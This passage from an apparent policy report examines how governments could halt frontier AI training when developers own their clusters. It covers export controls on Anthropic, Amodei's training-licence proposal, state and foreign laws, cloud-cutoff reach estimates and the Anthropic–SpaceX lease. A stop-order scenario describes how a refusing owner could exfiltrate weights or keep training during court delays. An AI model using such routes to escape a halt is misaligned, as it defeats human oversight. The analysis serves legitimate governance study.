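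Its legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also stated in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department had none. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised similar concerns.

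A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's authority. The law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary administrative review, so a challenger has to rely on claims like this or on the Constitution. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain American partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, which left the courts little time to rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* gives the dates, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement.

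The letter is the best evidence so far that the US government can act against a developer without going through its cloud providers. It went directly to Anthropic, so it would have had the same effect if Anthropic had owned every chip. But it restricted access to finished models. American staff could have continued training, and the main harm to research would have come from excluding foreign employees for two weeks. A developer with no customers and only American staff could have obeyed the letter without changing anything.

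### Amodei's proposal to block training

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would fill much of this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a general pause in AI development but wants to slow it enough to manage the risks. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each developer, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

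For an owned cluster, the testing proposal matters most. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei's condition is that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is an obvious example of what Amodei wants to avoid.

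This goes further than Anthropic's position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for power to block the deployment of dangerous models. A developer that never deploys its model publicly could largely escape such a rule. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June proposal was weaker still because its evaluators could not block deployment.

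Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the new plan close to "a license to train". He says Amodei now prefers limits based on what a model can do over limits based on computing power. This preference fits the evidence that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. But limits based on ability are harder to enforce against an unknown owner, because officials can measure a site's electricity use from outside, while they have to test a model to learn its abilities.

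*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot.

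Sacks has a good point about audits and embedded evaluators, which would cost a small company proportionally more. His point applies much less to the power to block training, which costs a developer nothing unless the government uses it. Congress could also limit the rules to frontier developers. But an exemption based on size would have to be narrow, because a company that can afford a reference cluster may be small in every other way.

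A new law would solve the Youngstown problem by putting the president's power in Jackson's strongest category. Such a law may not pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

### What developers have agreed to voluntarily

Existing federal AI policy relies on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part, according to Newsday. They may still find it hard to refuse. Later that month, one developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, Mayer Brown reports.

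The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its main subjects are internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord may lead a company's board to stop a risky run, but it gives the government no power to stop one and doesn't bind developers that haven't signed.

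### California and New York

The two main state laws on frontier AI require disclosure but do not authorize orders to stop work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

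New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

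Under both laws, officials could learn that something has gone wrong, but they would need another power to act. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, came closer to providing one. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, even during training, and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Europe, Britain and China

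Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act excludes research and development on models that are not yet on the market, so a private training run in Europe would be largely outside the Commission's reach until the developer released the model or put it into service.

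Britain has the broadest written emergency power of the three. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that prohibit activities or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious harm to people, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. Regulations can take effect immediately, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down. No government has used this part of the act, so nobody knows how readily a court would accept that a training run is an emergency.

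As introduced in November 2025, the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give binding instructions, on national security grounds, to operators of important digital services. It covers data centers that companies run only for themselves if the data centers have at least 10 megawatts of capacity, as both versions of the reference cluster do.

China's government has the least need for a specific law to halt AI work. State companies run the power grid, private companies depend on official goodwill, and courts rarely overrule the leadership on security matters. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt internal research, but that exemption would not protect a developer from officials determined to stop its work.

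China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for shutting down privately owned computing on a large scale. In June, Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. By July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's recorded share of world mining had fallen from more than two-fifths to almost nothing. By September it was back above a fifth, apparently because miners had restarted in secret. A mine is easier to hide than an AI cluster because its machines can work separately at many small sites. Even so, cutting the power worked only where officials kept looking for new connections.

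### A stop order at noon

Suppose an American company is halfway through a 90-day run on its own reference cluster. A foreign bank has lent the company money secured by the chips. The president declares an emergency, and at noon the Treasury serves an order under IEEPA that prohibits anyone from using the chips or transferring the model. The times below are estimates.

| Time | Owner complies | Owner refuses |
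|---|---|---|
| Noon | Company's lawyers and site manager receive the order | Same |
| By 12:05 p.m. | Run continues while lawyers read the order | Staff could already have copied the model elsewhere |
| By 2 p.m. | Engineers save a checkpoint and stop the run | Lawyers ask a federal judge to block the order |
| Evening | Inspectors check the job records and storage | Prosecutors seek a search warrant, and suppliers receive the order |
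| Day 2 or 3 | Company sues | Agents or the utility cut the power, unless a judge blocks the order |
| Following weeks | Run resumes from the checkpoint if the company wins | Prosecutors may bring charges |

Most companies would comply. A willful violation of IEEPA can bring up to 20 years in prison, and employees could face charges along with the company. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within a day, even though the letter had a weak legal basis. Stopping the run takes minutes, so most of the first two hours would be spent on legal review.

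Officials would then have to check that the run had stopped. A fall of tens of megawatts in the site's power use would suggest that it had, but steady power use would not mean the run was continuing, because the owner might have switched the chips to another job. Inspectors would need to see the software that assigns work to the chips. They would also need to keep checking, since the owner could restart the run from the checkpoint at any time.

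If the owner refused, the foreign loan would also allow the government to use an IEEPA order to forbid every American company to deal with the property, including the utility, the gas supplier and the repair contractor. These companies would face penalties for continuing, and none has the owner's reasons to resist. The order would provide a legal basis for cutting off the power, which electricity law does not. Without the loan or some other foreign interest, officials would probably have to persuade a judge that the run broke a different law before they could force anyone to cut the power.

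Agents with a warrant could also enter the site and have an electrician open the main breakers. If the building has its own generators, the agents would also have to shut down the backup supply. They would want to leave the cooling on until the chips had stopped.

Each day of delay would give the owner another 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or just over 1% of the run. If a judge blocked the order for 14 days, the owner would complete another 16% of the run. A run with less than two weeks left would finish before the judge had to decide again.

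A connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer a model with a trillion weights out of the data center in under three minutes. Officials who expected the operator to refuse would therefore try to have telecom carriers cut the outside links before serving the order to halt work. They would also have to seize or seal the storage, because it would still hold the half-trained model after the chips were shut off.

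## How much of frontier AI a cloud cutoff still reaches

At the end of 2025, a cloud cutoff that every provider joined could have reached about 48% of the computing power used by the five largest American developers. It could have completely stopped OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their computing power from cloud providers, but not Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. The share has probably grown, because OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding fastest. If they move to sites they lease or own, a cutoff could become unable to stop them completely while the share is still well above zero.

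### Two measures of reach

Reach can mean the number of developers that depend on an outside provider, or the share of frontier computing those developers use. By the first measure, the reach is two developers out of the five that Epoch AI covers. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 give the second:

(1,743,000 + 1,190,000) / 6,127,000 ≈ 48%.

The other three also rent some of their computing, but a cutoff would leave them with most of their chips.

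The table shows how the share changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Within reach (H100e) | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 2.93 million | 48% |
| Plus Meta's rentals, central estimate | 3.02 million | 49% |
| Plus Meta's rentals, high estimate | 3.21 million | 51% |
| Plus Meta's known contracts at their full rate | 3.57 million | 54% |
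| Low estimates for the two tenants, high for the three owners | 2.09 million | 30% |
| High estimates for the two tenants, low for the three owners | 3.90 million | 64% |

Meta's rentals make little difference to the share. The last two rows assume that all five estimates are wrong by as much as Epoch's 90% ranges allow, in whichever direction changes the share most, which is very unlikely. If the errors are independent, the share for the two tenants alone probably lies between 39% and 56%.

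In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about four times as much computing power by the end of the year, while the world total would roughly triple. If the other three developers grew only as fast as the world total, the two tenants would now have about 55% of the five developers' combined computing power.

These percentages leave out Chinese developers and all smaller developers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

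Only a government order to all the providers, or an agreement among them, could reach the full 48%. One provider acting alone could reach much less. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's two main campuses for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, about half of what Anthropic used. If Amazon had switched off both, Anthropic would still have had at least 490,000 H100e, enough for 15 reference clusters.

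### If the two tenants leave the cloud

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both companies are reportedly interested in owning computing capacity, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. The next table shows how the December 2025 figures would change if each company moved a quarter or half of its computing to dedicated leases or hardware it owns.

| | No move | A quarter moves | Half moves |
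|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the cloud (H100e) | 2.93 million | 2.20 million | 1.47 million |
| Share of the five developers' total | 48% | 36% | 24% |
| Outside the cloud, in reference clusters | 0 | 23 | 46 |
| Developers a cloud cutoff could stop completely | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI and Anthropic each moved a quarter of their computing capacity out of the cloud, OpenAI would have about 436,000 H100e outside it and Anthropic about 298,000. A cutoff would take away the other three-quarters, and they would probably have to turn away many customers. But either company could continue training frontier models on the capacity it had left.

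In the quarter scenario, cloud providers keep a veto over 75% of each tenant's computing, and in the half scenario over 50%. Who could stop the rest depends on how the developer holds it:

| How the developer holds the moved computing | Who keeps a veto | When they could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Leased chips in a leased building | Site operator | At any time in practice, though perhaps in breach of contract |
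| | Chip owner, lenders, guarantor and landlord | Normally after a default |
| Owned chips in a leased building | Landlord, and site operator if there is one | Normally after a default, or when the lease ends |
| Owned chips and building | Utility or fuel supplier | After unpaid bills or a legal order |
| | Lender, if any | Normally after a default |

A government could still try to cut off leased computing through the lessors and site operators. If the developers owned the computing outright, the government would have to act against them directly or have someone shut off their electricity.

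Anthropic isn't clearly heading for either scenario. Its leases under Anthropic Direct will cost $125.2 billion over five years, but it has also agreed to spend almost as much renting from SpaceX.

### Anthropic's lease with SpaceX

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Three months earlier, Elon Musk had called the company "evil" (Roytburg, 2026). Musk now wrote that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff and was impressed.

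Both sides also had commercial reasons. SpaceX was about to go public and had more computing capacity than its Grok models needed, while Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

The agreement grew quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms the two companies disclosed. The September figure in the table comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

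| Date | Terms disclosed or reported |
|---|---|
| May 6 | All of Colossus 1, with no price or length given |
| May 20 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in May and June, with 90 days' notice on either side |
| June 12 | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2, with no notice possible in the first three months |
| September 30 | Up to $84.5 billion in total |
| October 26 | Up to $120.5 billion, rising to about $3.1 billion a month in December, with no notice possible before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

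On May 28, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that was short at SpaceX's request. He wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, but promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", Reuters reported. The 180-day figure seemed to contradict the three-year term in SpaceX's filing. The June terms largely resolve the conflict, because three months without notice plus a 90-day notice period comes to about 180 days.

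Neither company has said how many chips the full $3.1 billion a month will pay for. If the added capacity costs between Anthropic's first rate and the higher rate Google pays SpaceX, the total would be 1.1 million to 1.35 million H100e. That is about as much as Anthropic used across all its providers at the end of 2025.

It may also be more than SpaceX keeps for itself. Epoch forecasts about 1.8 million H100e at Colossus 2 by early 2027. Adding Colossus 1 and subtracting all known rentals would leave SpaceXAI with perhaps 400,000 to 650,000 H100e.

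### Can Musk take the computing back?

Musk also wrote in May that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg points out that the official announcement did not include this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. SpaceX argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the agreements. The terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings cover only termination on notice.

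Musk may have been describing an ordinary acceptable-use clause, like the AWS terms that allow immediate suspension of a customer that poses a security risk. Such a clause could let SpaceX suspend Anthropic's access within hours. Without one, SpaceX probably couldn't end the lease before April 2027 unless Anthropic violated the lease terms. A 90-day training run that began in early December would finish before then.

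A cutoff would also cost SpaceX a large share of its revenue. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the $7.6 billion in AI revenue that Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

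In June SpaceX told the commission that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or its own models. That was plausible during a severe shortage, but is less plausible now that Anthropic's monthly fee is rising to two and a half times the original and there is a surplus of servers.

A cutoff would hurt Anthropic too. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other providers would cost it $3 billion to $5 billion, but made that estimate when the fee was still $1.25 billion a month. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years. His main doubt was whether Musk would change his mind.

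So far the two companies' shared interest has outweighed their quarrels. In November the agreements were still in place despite Musk's public criticism of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That month Musk said Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026), though he is the only known source for the request. By comparison, SpaceX's three Colossus buildings had about 1 gigawatt of computing equipment in March.

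Until May, SpaceX's ownership of Colossus mainly protected its own AI work from a cutoff. Now it also lets SpaceX cut off a rival. Other developers with spare chips could gain the same power by renting them out, and Google already has it over Anthropic.

### Does ownership weaken outside oversight?

The main argument that who owns a cluster matters to a cloud cutoff follows from Heim and colleagues' plan to use compute providers as enforcers, which works best when the provider is independent of the developer. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI division, made a related point about the SpaceX lease when he told Roytburg that whoever controls the data center controls how AI is used.

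The three developers that own most of their chips used 52% of the five developers' computing in December 2025, so more than half of it already had no independent provider that could cut it off. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought their own clusters, they would remove that check from the rest. The SpaceX lease extended the check by putting more of Anthropic's work on machines that someone else controls.

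Some observers doubt that a provider's power to cut off customers is a useful check. Willison objects that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Munster thinks the wording of the cutoff right matters less than who holds it.

Providers also have conflicting interests. According to Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. In its filing, Anthropic also listed up to $20 billion in potential infrastructure financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Such a provider would lose money by stopping a dangerous project and might gain by stopping a safe one that competes with its own.

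The SpaceX lease supports this. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it would lose a third of its revenue but weaken a rival. No provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer on safety grounds. These are strong reasons not to rely on providers to act voluntarily.

This argument is much weaker against a government order, because a provider's motives matter less when it has to obey. A provider can also carry out an order within minutes and keep its other customers, while an owner would be halting its own project. So when a developer leaves the cloud, governments mainly lose a fast way to enforce an order.

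A more optimistic view is that governments can restrict frontier AI without a cloud cutoff, because large sites are few and easy to see. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that frontier AI needs so much specialized hardware that governments can detect, measure and restrict it. Dario Amodei's November proposal would also apply directly to developers, whoever owned their chips.

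Most of SpaceX's computing is at two campuses that outsiders can watch from the air. An order to halt work at Colossus 1 could also stop Anthropic's work there, even though Anthropic owns none of the chips. Google and Meta spread their chips over many more sites, but officials know where to find both companies.

Even when officials can see a site, US law still gives them no clear power to stop it. They may also not want to act. In the Southaven case, the Justice Department went to court to keep xAI's turbines running. A reference cluster in a former factory is also far less conspicuous than Colossus.

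Regulating the largest developers directly would be better than relying on cloud cutoffs, because it would also cover the 52% that a cutoff misses, but the United States doesn't yet have such regulation. Until it does, each time a frontier developer moves from the cloud to its own cluster, officials lose a practical way to stop its work. They lose less when it moves to a dedicated lease, since an outside company may still operate the machines.

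### Who would a cutoff hurt most?

The effect depends on what chips an actor already has and how quickly it could get more.

| Actor | Effect of a complete cloud cutoff | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Established lab that rents | Loses nearly all research and service at once | Sites it leases or owns, once they open |
| Established lab that owns | Loses a small part of its capacity | Its existing chips |
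| New, well-funded entrant | Probably stops | Buying a cluster, in 5 to 17 months if it finds a suitable building |
| Small actor that trains models | Stops, or shrinks to a few chips | Used chips, for smaller models |
| Small actor that runs a published model | Short interruption | One server with used chips |
| State | Loses what it rents abroad | Domestic chips and sites |

A complete cutoff would damage OpenAI and Anthropic the most, which also gives governments a reason to hesitate. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and in 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between research and running models. An order that stopped only its training would spare those users, but cloud providers normally can't tell which work is training.

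A cutoff would be most effective against a new entrant. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a start-up that builds AI models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. At the price Google pays, the monthly payment would rent about 18,000 Blackwell chips, or 45,000 H100e, which is 1.4 times the capacity of the reference cluster. Reflection could therefore do a run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

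Owning that much capacity would cost about $1 billion to $1.4 billion up front, which equals seven to nine months of Reflection's rent. An entrant with this much money therefore rents mainly to start sooner. SpaceX says its cloud contracts can typically be terminated on 90 days' notice, which is too little time to build a replacement.

Small actors differ more in how much they depend on the cloud. A university group or small start-up that trains its own models has no cheap substitute for it, so a broad cutoff would hurt it badly even if it had done nothing wrong. A criminal group that only wants to run a published model could do so on about eight used A100s. If it rented computing instead, a provider would struggle to find it among its many customers, and the group could open an account elsewhere.

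States are best able to replace the cloud computing they lose in a cutoff. A government can pay for a cluster, give it priority for power, and waive its own planning rules, though it still needs someone to sell it chips. Until it has built its own cluster, a country that runs its national AI project on American clouds is exposed to Washington's decisions, so the threat of a cutoff gives it a reason to start early.

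China already faces a partial cutoff under the Commerce Department's November limit on overseas rentals. Developers that lose rented capacity will have to compete for the chips inside China.
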